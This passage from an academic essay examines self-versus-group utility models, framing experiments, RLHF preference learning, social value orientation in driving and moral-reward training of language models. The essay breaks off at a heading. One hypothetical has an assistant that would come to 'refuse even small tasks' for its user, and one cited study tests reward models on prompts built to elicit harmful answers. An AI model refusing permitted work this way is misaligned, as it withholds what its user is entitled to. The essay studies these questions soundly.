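The "Wall Street Game" experiment that Crawl Across the Ocean counted in Margolis's favour comes from *The Name of the Game* (2004), by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross. Advisers in Stanford dormitories nominated students they thought especially likely or unlikely to cooperate. Pairs of these students then played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters called the game either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game, and changed nothing else.

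About two-thirds of the students cooperated in the first round when the game was called the Community Game, and about one-third when it was called the Wall Street Game. The nominations by advisers, who lived in the same building as the students, made hardly any difference.

The name might have made people care more about the other player, or changed what they expected the other player to do. Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues separated these explanations in *Social Framing Effects: Preferences or Beliefs?* (2012). They also found more cooperation under the name "Community Game" than under "Stock Market Game", but the difference disappeared when only one of the two players had a choice, or when the players moved one after the other. If the name had made people care more about the other player, it should have raised cooperation in those versions too, so it seems to have worked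 by changing what players expected of each other.

That allows the weight to stay stable, because someone with a stable disposition to cooperate if others do will behave differently when the name changes their expectations. But such a person looks more like Sugden's reciprocator, or like Ana with her assurance ranking, than like the Smith of 1982.

Expectations about the other player can't explain every effect of wording, since in a dictator game the other player does nothing. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, review an experiment by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber in which some dictators started with $10 and could give part of it away. For others, the money started out evenly split between the two players, and they could give some, take some or change nothing. Both versions allowed the same final divisions, but people were more generous in the second.

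Krupka and Weber attributed the difference to norms. They asked other people to rate how socially appropriate each action was, and paid them for giving the most common answer. The raters rated taking the other person's money as much less appropriate than not giving, even when the result was the same.

Their model scores an action a as

V(π(a)) + γ·N(a)

where π(a) is the money that the person ends up with, V is its value to them, N(a) is how appropriate the action is, and γ is how much the person cares about that. Suppose that V is just the number of dollars, γ is 3, and an even split has an N of 1. Keeping all $10 might have an N of −0.5 if it means not giving, and −1 if it means taking. In the first version, keeping everything scores 8.5 and splitting scores 8, so the person keeps the money. In the second, keeping everything scores 7, so they split it. (The ratings here are invented to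 keep the sums short.)

Context changed the moral *score* of an action, but the person's weight, γ, stayed the same. This distinction is easy to miss because a higher score or a higher weight would make the person more generous. It also makes the model testable, since the researcher can collect the ratings before anybody plays.

Researchers still disagree about whose norms matter. Capraro and Perc argue that personal norms, what people themselves believe is right, matter more than what they think others approve of. In one study they describe, advice about what others approve of made dictators more generous only when their choices were public. In another, asking people before they played what they thought was morally right strongly affected their gifts, and the effect carried over into a later prisoner's dilemma. But researchers can't pay people for reporting their own norms correctly, as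 Krupka and Weber did with social norms, so participants may describe a norm that flatters them.

Norms can also depend on which options are available. In *Moral Costs and Rational Choice Theory*, Cox, List and colleagues studied games with more than 325 dictators and found that their sharing broke a consistency rule much like the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They explain this with "moral reference points", which depend on the available options and which people use to judge their choices.

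Wording doesn't always matter, though. Isaksen, Brekke and Richter (2018), in *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons*, found that describing contributions as a benefit to others, rather than their absence as a harm, raised contributions in the simplest public-goods game. It had no effect in a game with a more complicated payoff or in one about sharing a common resource. By contrast, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues mention an experiment by Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston in which crowding out was either zero or complete, the two textbook predictions, depending only on how the experimenters described the tax. Margolis's equation left open whether Smith counts a tax towards his fair share, and the answer may depend on whether anyone draws his attention to the tax.

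### How much people differ

A weight can be stable for each person and still vary widely between people. Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger tested this for homo moralis in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2024). Participants made choices in sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games with a range of payoffs, and reported what they expected others to do. These data let the researchers estimate κ, the degree of Kantian morality, separately from altruism, spite and dislike of inequality.

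They found that individuals differed greatly, but that grouping them into two or three types summarised the differences fairly well. People of one type held a Kantian morality, meaning that they cared what would happen if everybody acted as they did, and also disliked inequality. People of another type combined the same morality with spite, meaning that they disliked seeing others do well.

The second combination would be hard to describe with a single weight on the good of the group, because someone can put a high value on doing the right thing and a negative value on other people's success. However, the estimates assume that each person's κ is the same in every game, so they show how people differ but not whether κ would shift after a good deed or in a game with a friendlier name.

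There is some evidence that a moral motive measured in one setting carries over to others. Levine, in *Behavioral Mechanism Design as a Benchmark for Experimental Studies*, assumes that some players are selfish, some play at random, and some are ethical players who will "do their bit" for the common good, up to a limit. Levine set the size of that commitment using dictator games and found that the model fitted fifteen other experiments well, including ultimatum and public-goods games. This limited sense of duty resembles Margolis's fair share, but the limit doesn't need to change with each gift.

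### An experiment that would separate the views

The view that people put a constant weight on results alone is the easiest to reject. It can't explain why the students who bought books offset less of the foundation's gift once the child had plenty, or why people treat giving and taking differently even when the money ends up in the same place. It remains a good approximation where the need is acute and the donor can see it. Margolis's claim that people also care about their own participation has held up well, but his rule that past giving raises the weight has little direct support. Reciprocity and norms explain effects that his 1982 equation leaves out.

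The missing experiment would vary how much people have already given without making them poorer. Suppose researchers ask several hundred residents of a town to give to its library fund. They offer a generous match to a randomly chosen half, which should lead that half to give more. Some weeks later, they use an unexpected bonus to bring everyone's balance back to $100 and ask again, in private and with no match. A fixed weight predicts the same gifts from both halves. Margolis's rule predicts smaller gifts from the half that gave more the first time, like Smith's $5.51 instead of $9.25. If the first gift strengthened people's commitment, that half would again give more than the other.

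Before the second request, the researchers could also tell some residents, truthfully, that their neighbours had been giving more than expected. Sugden predicts that this will raise gifts, while Margolis predicts that it will lower them or leave them unchanged. A library suits this part of the test because the residents benefit from it, so reciprocity applies. A separate group would rate beforehand how appropriate it is to refuse a second request, which would show whether any change in giving simply followed the norm.

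The private setting matters because licensing seems to depend mostly on being seen. The bonus has to look unrelated to the first gift, or people may treat it as a refund and stop counting what they gave. Even a clear result in Margolis's favour would be evidence about the weight and not about the number of utility functions, because a single function that included everything a resident had given to the library that season would predict the same drop.

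## What a preference learner could and could not recover

The library experiment would need unusually rich data. Preference learners, systems that infer what people value from their choices, ratings or comparisons, usually have much less. The most widely used ones help train chatbots. A company shows people two answers to the same question, asks which is better, and trains the chatbot to give answers like the ones people chose. Someone with both an S and a G could choose by either, and the company often doesn't know which they used.

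### Fitting scores to comparisons

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company first builds a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where r(a) and r(b) are the two scores. Equal scores make the chance 50%, a lead of 1 point makes it 73%, and a lead of 3 points makes it 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 5 points to every answer changes none of the predictions. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

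The model assigns everybody the same set of scores, so it treats disagreement as noise. If people want different things, there may be no set of scores that fits their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that fitting the model then gives the closest approximation to people's choices that the model allows, and that pairs compared more often count for more.

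### When nobody records the standpoint

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data, such as who they are or what instructions they had. A person's standpoint, meaning whether they answer for their own interest or for the group's, is also hidden context unless somebody records it.

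They prove that when people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count depends on how often it beats the other options on average. The orders match because, at the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually had, so an option with more total wins needs a higher score.

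Suppose residents of the town with the park compare three plans for Saturday. Plan A is to stay at home, B is to help for two hours, and C is to help all day. This time the park has so many volunteers that they will get in each other's way by the afternoon, so G ranks the plans B, C, A. S still ranks them A, B, C. Residents use S to answer 60% of the comparisons and G to answer the other 40%.

| Comparison | How often residents prefer the first plan | What the fitted model predicts |
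|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Each plan's win rates add up to 1.2 for A (0.6 + 0.6), 1.4 for B (0.4 + 1) and 0.4 for C (0.4 + 0). So the learner ranks B first, with a score of 1.55 against 1.24 for A and 0 for C, although residents prefer A to B in 60% of direct comparisons. If the company removes C from the data, the learner ranks A first.

Both standards rank C below B, so no resident would pick C when B was available. But including C in the data helps B relative to A, because B always beats C, while A loses to C whenever a resident answers by G. With C included, A comes first only if residents answer more than two-thirds of the comparisons by S, rather than more than half without it.

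The learned compromise between S and G therefore depends on which plans the company happened to include, not on any resident's W, the threshold a sacrifice for the group has to meet. The 60% measures only how often people answered for themselves, which might reflect the question's wording. Residents who never volunteer and residents who volunteer every week could produce the same table.

The learned ranking also depends on how often each plan appears. If the company draws the plans for each comparison at random, and A and B are equally common, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much respondents liked each option and calculated the ranking a learner would produce. By changing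 how often each option appeared, they could change the ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136. These results are calculations from survey answers, not tests of a trained chatbot, but the problem would remain even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on a real dataset with mixed labels, from the AI company Anthropic. People had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. This resembles the split between S and G, since a harmful answer may be just what the person asking wants. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, without marking which labels were which. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

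| Labels used in training | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with people about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases. Nobody had decided that a quarter was the right balance.

### Different values behind the same choices

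Comparisons also don't show how much better one plan is than another. In the crowded park, suppose S gives plans A, B and C 10, 7 and 2 points, and G gives them 0, 4 and 3. If we weight the two standards by how often residents use them, A averages 6 points and B 5.8. If G's numbers were twice as large, B would average 7.4 and A would still average 6, but residents would answer every comparison as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when the context is hidden, no method can always recover the order of the average utilities from comparisons alone, however many it has.

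Labeling each answer with its standpoint would not remove this ambiguity. Margolis's donor, Smith, gives a dollar away when G'/S' is above W. Multiplying G and W by the same positive number leaves all his choices unchanged, so the learner can't use them to determine W and the scale of G separately.

Whether this matters depends on what the system is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when several reward functions fit the data equally well, the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. A system that only predicts Smith's gifts can double both G and W without changing its predictions. But suppose its designers think Smith is too hard on the group and set W to 1. With the functions from the earlier example, the system would give away $50 of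 his $100. If it had instead learned G in units half as large, which doubles every G' and fits Smith's past choices equally well, it would give away $75.

Choices alone may not even show which standard is S and which is G. In the original park example, a resident who adds S and G gets totals of 10 + 0, 7 + 4 and 2 + 8. Swapping S and G gives the same totals, and so does assuming that the resident has no G and enjoys parks. A learner that sees only what the resident does therefore can't tell whether the resident acts from duty or enjoyment.

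In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. When Clara goes to the cinema instead of visiting her friend in hospital, she may care little about her friend, or she may care a great deal and be weak-willed. A helpful system would book her ticket in the first case and perhaps remind her of visiting hours in the second.

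Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation won't settle this, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Clara might want nothing and act purely by rule, she might want exactly what she does at every moment, or she might hate everything she does and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants. Each of these takes less information to describe than a realistic account of her values and weaknesses. So a learner needs what they call normative assumptions about what people want or how they fall short of it, which observation alone can't supply.

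Their result covers every conceivable planner, most of which no sensible designer would take seriously. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they share some normative assumptions. But in a two-utility model, the allocation rule is part of the planner, and people disagree about allocation rules. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the study of ambiguity to learners that assume the wrong decision rule. For example, a learner that assumed Smith's weight was fixed would expect him to give away all of a raise, when he actually keeps most of it.

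*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examines when a learner can separate what an agent wants for itself from how altruistic it is. Even a learner that knows how altruistic the agents are can't always work out what they want for themselves by watching a single group. Observing them in several groups can make this possible, and under the same conditions the learner doesn't need to know their levels of altruism in advance. If Ana fishes carefully beside Ben, she may be thinking of his catch or may just like fishing slowly. If she speeds up when a stranger takes his place, concern for Ben becomes the more likely explanation. But this approach needs a model of how altruism works, and someone whose G favours a town without pubs, whatever the other residents want, would be harder to fit into it.

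### How newer reward models handle disagreement

Many reward models from 2025 and 2026 no longer use one set of scores for everybody. But they mostly model differences between people, which doesn't solve the problem of one person with two standards.

The simplest change gives each person a number for how closely their answers follow the shared scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as a common approach but notes that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of question but not others. In the park example, if most people answer by S, the residents who answer by G would also wrongly appear careless.

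*PEBS* (2026) adjusts a pooled reward model for each rater, because the pooled model fits an average rater who matches no actual person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a new person's scores from a few comparisons. Either method could distinguish a selfish resident from a public-spirited one. But a resident who answers by S on some questions and by G on others would still get one set of scores, which would depend on whether the data included plan C.

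A reward model can also contain several smaller models, called experts, and a router that decides how much to rely on each. In *PrefMoE* (2026), this design barely outperformed a similar model with a single encoder when 10 people had labelled the data, but did substantially better with 100. The tests used simulated control tasks, so the disagreements weren't about morality. *AllotNet* (2026) applies the idea to moral judgements about humanitarian aid, with several sets of values and a gate that uses recorded facts to choose between them. That would suit the park well if the standpoint were one of those facts. *AllotNet* was validated on an artificial population whose values had been planted. This is a good way to check whether a method can find those values, but it provides little evidence about how real people divide theirs.

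Other methods try to measure the disagreement without explaining it. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% with only harmlessness labels and 53% with both. The drop showed that the mixed labels depended on something the model wasn't given. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, another version scored the harmful answer higher in only 13.4% of cases, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also estimates an average and a spread for each answer. The organizers could infer from a wide spread for helping all day that residents disagree about it, but not whether the objection came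 from S or from G.

Response times might supply some of the missing information about stakes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to estimate the average preference of a mixed, anonymous group. The idea is that people usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, so speed roughly measures its intensity. In the park, quick answers in favour of helping would suggest that G's numbers are large. But people also answer quickly out of habit, and someone torn between duty and comfort might answer slowly because both matter a great deal.

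*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every such method contains a rule for combining people's judgements, whether or not its designers meant to choose one. The same applies when one person holds both of the judgements being combined.

### Better data

The most direct remedy is to record the standpoint. The organizers could ask residents which plan is best for them, which is best for the town and which they would choose. The first two answers give the orders of S and G, and the third shows the compromise.

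Instructions alone can leave the standpoint vague. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), more than 3,000 annotators in five countries were told to rely only on their own opinions. But they were also asked to consider their "personal preferences, values, and interests", and a person's values may include a G. The right standpoint also depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one view on which annotators extend the designers' judgement to new cases, so they should answer as the designers would. On another, they provide evidence, for example of what their community believes. A resident could answer the same question differently under these two views.

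Without such labels, it would help to know which answers came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish lasting disagreement from noise, or from people who have no preference but must pick something. Asking the same person again reveals lasting disagreement, and letting people abstain reveals a lack of preference. If 60% of residents always prefer A to B and the rest always prefer B, two different residents disagree 48% of the time, but each resident always gives the same answer. If every resident instead answers by S on a random 60% of occasions, two answers from the same resident also differ 48% of the time.

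Saravanan and colleagues' method would classify the second case as noise, although each answer follows one of two clear standards. Asking each person for several different comparisons in one sitting could reveal these standards, if people keep to one standpoint throughout. Residents who chose A over B would then also choose A over C, and the others would reject A both times. The learner could recover both orders, but somebody would still have to specify which one was S.

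To learn about W, researchers need to vary how much good a sacrifice does while keeping the size of the sacrifice the same. Suppose Smith must give up $10 each time, and the benefit to other people varies from $5 to $50. If he starts giving at about $18, his W is about 1.8, as long as a dollar to somebody else counts as much in G as a dollar to him counts in S. That condition is a normative assumption that sets the scale of W. If Smith thinks the recipients deserve only half as much concern as he does, his G' is half as large as the researchers assume and his W is about 0.9. Goeree and colleagues' experiment with tokens came close to this design, but most chatbot data don't record what anyone gives up as a result of an answer.

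If W changes as Margolis thought, a learner also needs a record of past giving. Without one, it observes Smith giving different amounts out of the same $100. His history is then hidden context, which the learner will average over.

Choices from larger menus can reveal things that pairs don't. For example, data that contained only pairs would not show that a resident stays at home until the organizers cancel the all-day shift. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that choices among three options are necessary for learning about hidden differences between people. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) shows that choices from menus of two and three options are enough to recover every part of one two-system model and to predict choices from larger menus. The method checks how a third option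 changes the relative popularity of the other two. That model's two systems aren't S and G, and the result depends on the model's particular rule.

People can also explain their choices. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, asked about 1,000 people to rate criteria for a good chatbot answer from −10 to 10 and to add their own. In a later test, scores based on these criteria correctly predicted an individual's preferred answer a little over 60% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to replace observing what people choose. The criteria are more useful for learning why people chose an answer, such as whether they wanted to help the person asking or to protect somebody else.

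### Whose sacrifices count?

Suppose a learner has all these data and works out Smith's S, G and W. Smith then asks an assistant built on the learner to manage his money and run errands. The assistant can't simply apply Smith's rule, because in Margolis's model W rises with what Smith himself has given up.

Even with gifts of money, it can be unclear whether Smith has done part of his share. If the assistant gave away $5 of his money last week without telling him, he is $5 poorer but did nothing himself. The model has no rule for whether such a gift counts, or whether a tax does.

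It is harder to decide how to count the assistant's errands. Suppose it spends all night writing a grant application for the library, which costs Smith 5 cents. If the assistant counts its own work as Smith's giving, his W will rise with every such night until the assistant refuses even small tasks, such as writing the library a two-line letter. If it counts only what Smith loses, his W hardly moves. With a W of 1.815, an errand that costs him 5 cents needs to do only about 9 cents' worth of good, so the assistant should work for the town nearly every night. Smith may be delighted by this, but we can't tell from his past choices, because helping the library always used to take him an evening.

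The strongest reason to copy Smith's compromise anyway is that he is entitled to decide how much of his own money to give away. An assistant that gave more because it had found a nobler self in him would be overruling him. An assistant can also infer the compromise from his choices more reliably than anything else, and doubling G and W does no harm as long as the assistant only does what he would do. Even the rise in W may be worth copying, because Margolis thought it protected people from free riders, and a generous assistant would be an easy target for them.

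But a compromise is only right for the circumstances in which Smith made it. Once a machine does the work, what he gives up changes while the benefit to the town stays the same, and a system that has learned S and G separately can account for this. It can also tell him that two plans differ mainly in what they do for other people, and let him choose. This would help someone like the donor in the discussion of Sen's meta-rankings who was ashamed of giving so little. A system that had learned only what that donor gives would keep giving too little on the donor's behalf.

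Keeping S and G apart matters even more when a system acts for many people. Suppose a town asks a system to choose between two sites for a bus stop. Ana would gain 3 points from the first site, and Ben would gain 4 from the second. Clara doesn't take the bus, but she is Ana's friend and cares half as much about Ana's gain as Ana does. If the system adds up what each person would gain, the second site wins by 4 to 3. If it adds up their compromises between S and G, the first wins by 4.5 to 4, because it counts half of Ana's gain again for Clara. Harsanyi's impartial judge needs to know what each person would gain, and a learner can't extract that from the compromises.

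The drawback is that somebody has to decide how to recombine S and G. Shirali and colleagues say that how to combine different people's preferences is a social and policy question as well as a technical one, and the same is true here. A company that stores Smith's S and G separately could set W wherever it liked and still claim to be acting on his values. It is probably safest to keep the two standards separate, use Smith's own compromise whenever the assistant spends his money or time, and ask him about cases like the all-night grant application, where he has never had to make such a compromise.

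## Preference learners that already separate self and group

Several existing systems do part of what Smith's assistant would need to do. Each has one term for somebody's own good and another for other people's good or for morality, plus a rule for combining them. Researchers built the earlier systems to understand people, and most of the recent ones to shape how a machine behaves.

### Letting another car in

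Suppose Clara is driving on a busy highway when another car tries to merge in front of her. A self-driving car in that position would like to know whether she will make room. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, tried to predict this by estimating how much each driver cares about the other. They described a driver like Clara with the formula

cos(φ)·r₁ + sin(φ)·r₂

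where r₁ is her own reward and r₂ is the other driver's. The rewards depend on things like delay, comfort and the distance between cars. The angle φ is her "social value orientation", a measure from psychology. At 0° she cares only about herself, at 45° she cares equally about both drivers, and at 90° she cares only about the other one. At −45° she is competitive and wants to do better than the other driver.

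This is the fixed-weight rule, S + θG, with θ equal to tan φ. If the rewards are on a common scale, Margolis's Smith, with a W of 1.815, would have an angle of about 29°. But G here is only the other driver's reward, so it leaves out any view Clara has about what would be good for traffic in general.

Schwarting's team learned the reward functions from recordings of drivers on US Highway 101, by finding rewards that would make the recorded driving sensible. To estimate a car's φ, their system predicts the car's path for various values of φ and picks the value whose predicted path best matches the actual one. The predictions assume that each driver responds as well as possible to the others.

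The table shows the prediction errors for 92 merges, relative to a simpler method that treats other cars as moving obstacles.

| How the system models drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| Other cars are moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other but are selfish | 0.947 |
| Each driver has the best single φ for that merge | 0.821 |
| φ can change during the merge | 0.753 |

Adding concern for the other driver to the selfish model reduces the error by 13% if φ stays the same throughout a merge, and by 20% if φ can change. The comparison slightly favors the model with concern, because the selfish model had no similar parameter to adjust for each driver. A better baseline would be a selfish driver with an adjustable level of caution, because cautious drivers also leave gaps.

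The changes in φ are consistent with Margolis's rule but do not establish it. In one merge, a driver first refuses to make room, then drops back to let the other car in, and afterwards closes the gap. The estimated φ rises and then falls, as it would if the driver stopped giving after doing a fair share. But a driver with a constant weight could behave the same way, because making room helps most when the other car is running out of lane and helps nobody once it is in. The later estimates are also unreliable: in a simulated merge where Schwarting and colleagues knew that the true angle was 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the cars were interacting and drifted away afterwards. To test Margolis's rule, researchers would have to follow the same driver past several on-ramps and see whether letting in one car made them less willing to let in the next.

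Later driving research often used φ to design the self-driving car itself. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies the formula to a car meeting a pedestrian, and keeps the angle between 0° and 90° so that the car yields when necessary. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) finds that the angle that produces the best traffic lies somewhere between pure selfishness and pure altruism. *RACE-SM* (2024) includes social value orientation in the reward of a car that is learning to merge. In all three, φ sets how considerate the car should be, so it doesn't measure what human drivers value.

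*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) stays closer to the original purpose by modeling each human driver with two hidden traits, one for cooperativeness and one for personal goals such as saving time. The second trait is useful because a driver who leaves a wide gap may be kind or may be in no hurry.

### Whose welfare counts

Drivers deal with whoever is next to them, but most moral choices also involve deciding whom to care about. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, modelled how a child might learn this by watching adults. In their model, a person values an outcome at

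(1 − γ)·(own welfare) + γ·Σ αⱼ·(person j's welfare)

where γ is the person's overall concern for others and αⱼ is the weight on person j. The αs come from a few general principles, which give weight to relatives, to members of one's own group, to people with whom one exchanges favours, to members of a wider cooperative community, and to everyone.

For example, suppose Clara puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.2 on relatives, 0.1 on people from her town, 0.1 on people who do her favours and 0.1 on everyone. Her sister, who lives in the same town but never does her favours, has an α of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. A stranger from abroad has an α of 0.1. Since γ is 0.5, Clara will make a sacrifice for her sister if her sister gains more than 2.5 times what Clara loses. She will make one for the stranger only if the stranger gains more than 10 times what Clara loses, so in effect she has a different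 W for each person.

This specifies whose good G measures, which Margolis's model doesn't, but it can't represent a G like the teetotaller's, which isn't a sum of other people's welfare as they experience it.

The learner in this model receives data on people's choices, how each option affects everyone's welfare, who is related to whom, and who belongs to which group, but it has to infer who exchanges favours. It assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so it can make a reasonable estimate of a person's weights from only a few of their choices.

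Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the learner on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups, using 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observed choices. Most of the choices came from the learner's own relatives and group. It quickly inferred their weights but remained quite uncertain about the other group's. Since the same formula had generated the choices, the test shows that the method can recover such weights when they exist, but not that people have them.

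The learner can also change its own weights in response to its attachments, but not its past sacrifices. It shifts them towards the weights of people it values, and it adjusts its principles to fit its feelings about individuals, as Huckleberry Finn does when his friendship with the runaway slave Jim conflicts with what he has been taught about race. In one simulation, a learner with narrow loyalties became attached to someone outside the cooperative community, and the only consistent way to value that outsider was to put a high weight on everyone.

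Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied a similar method to real answers from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They estimated weights for individual respondents and for the groups they belonged to. But respondents answer as onlookers, so their answers show how they weigh strangers against each other, not how much they would give up themselves. These answers therefore can't be used to estimate the self-interested half of the original formula.

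*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) replaces weights on people's welfare with rules that a community follows. Its learner infers from people's behaviour both what they want and which rules restrict them. For instance, someone who waits at a red light on an empty street is probably following a rule rather than weighing anybody's welfare. The approach is the constraint version of a two-utility model.

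### Training a language model on a utility function

In the systems described so far that learn from people, each weight describes a real person. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, instead started from a utility function and trained a language model to follow it. They chose Alger and Weibull's homo moralis, which gives a weight of 1 − κ to the player's own payoff and κ to the payoff the player would get if the other player did the same thing.

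They used two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with κ set to 0 for the "rational" copy and one half for the "moral" copy. They trained each copy on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The examples contained the payoffs, the reasoning and the best strategy according to the formula. The only human data in them were average expectations about how other players behave.

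The next table shows how often each copy cooperated in six new versions of the game. The figures for people come from van Leeuwen and Alger's experiments.

| | When moving first | In reply to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% |
| GPT-4o before this training | 97% | 98% |
| Rational copy | 100% | 0% |
| Moral copy | 98% | 89% |

The replies are better evidence about κ than the opening moves. A selfish player may open by cooperating in the hope that the other player will reciprocate, but has no reason to reciprocate when moving second. The moral copy predicted that 80% of players would reciprocate, although the rate assumed in its training examples was 28%. Given its predictions, even a selfish player would have opened by cooperating in five of the six games.

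The moral copy had also learned something more specific than being nice, since its rate of reciprocating dropped to 32% in a game where both terms of the homo moralis formula favor cheating. In that game, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points, but a second player who cheated got 90 and left the first with 10. If everyone cooperated when moving first and cheated when moving second, someone equally likely to be in either position would average 50 points.

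The rational copy made a clearer mistake by always opening with cooperation, even when its own stated expectations implied that cheating would earn about 50 points and cooperating only about 28.

Lu and colleagues then tried to recover κ from the choices. They estimated 0.41 for the moral copy, which should have been 0.5, and 0.17 for the rational copy, which should have been 0. They suggest that κ is hard to estimate when players expect others to act as they do, because the two terms of the formula are nearly equal. For both copies, the estimates also included a penalty for being ahead of the other player, which wasn't in the training formula. So the utility function estimated from a model's choices may differ from the one it was trained on.

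Tests outside these games are less encouraging. Lu's team had pairs of models set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The usual competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.93. A homo moralis firm should charge more than 1.47, because both firms earn more when both raise their prices a little. With κ at one half, the formula gives a price of about 1.71 for a single round. But when the prompt encouraged competition, two copies of the moral model often charged slightly less than 1.47. Lower prices benefit customers, whom the formula leaves out. Perhaps the training strengthened a broad idea of good behaviour that GPT-4o already had.

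Lu and colleagues also asked the models about buying a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save 20 pedestrians. The moral copy's willingness to buy was about 66 out of 100, whether the other passenger was a relative or a coworker. The rational copy's was 20 with a relative and 87.5 with a coworker. Lu and colleagues interpret this as self-interest responding to personal stakes. But the buyer is in the car both times, so a selfish buyer should want a car that protects its passengers, and the rational copy's scores for that car were only 0 and about 1.

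### Moral rewards in repeated games

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The models received moral rewards, which the researchers designed by hand instead of learning them from human feedback.

In the utilitarian version, the reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, or S + θG with θ = 1 and G as the other player's payoff. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3 points, and mutual defection pays each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore always gives a higher total, 6 instead of 4 if the other player cooperates and 4 instead of 2 if the other player defects. A utilitarian player would keep cooperating even with someone who always defects.

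The deontological version, based on duties rather than results, penalizes the model for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, but not for retaliating. A combined version adds this penalty to the model's own payoff. It comes closest to a two-utility model because it includes both self-interest and a duty that can conflict with it.

The duty depends on the *other* player's last move, so it is the same for a model that has cooperated ten times in a row as for one that has never cooperated. In this respect, the model resembles Sugden's reciprocator more than Margolis's Smith.

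Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show how far the lessons generalize. But *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that a model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated environments. This happened only after training on repeated public-goods games, not on two-player games of reciprocity. One possible reason is that a model with a single partner can do well by reacting to that partner, without learning anything about the good of a group.

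In these designs, the researchers decide what counts as moral. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025), also by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, proposes combining predefined moral rewards with learned ones, which would give people's own judgements a role again.

### Rules written by hand

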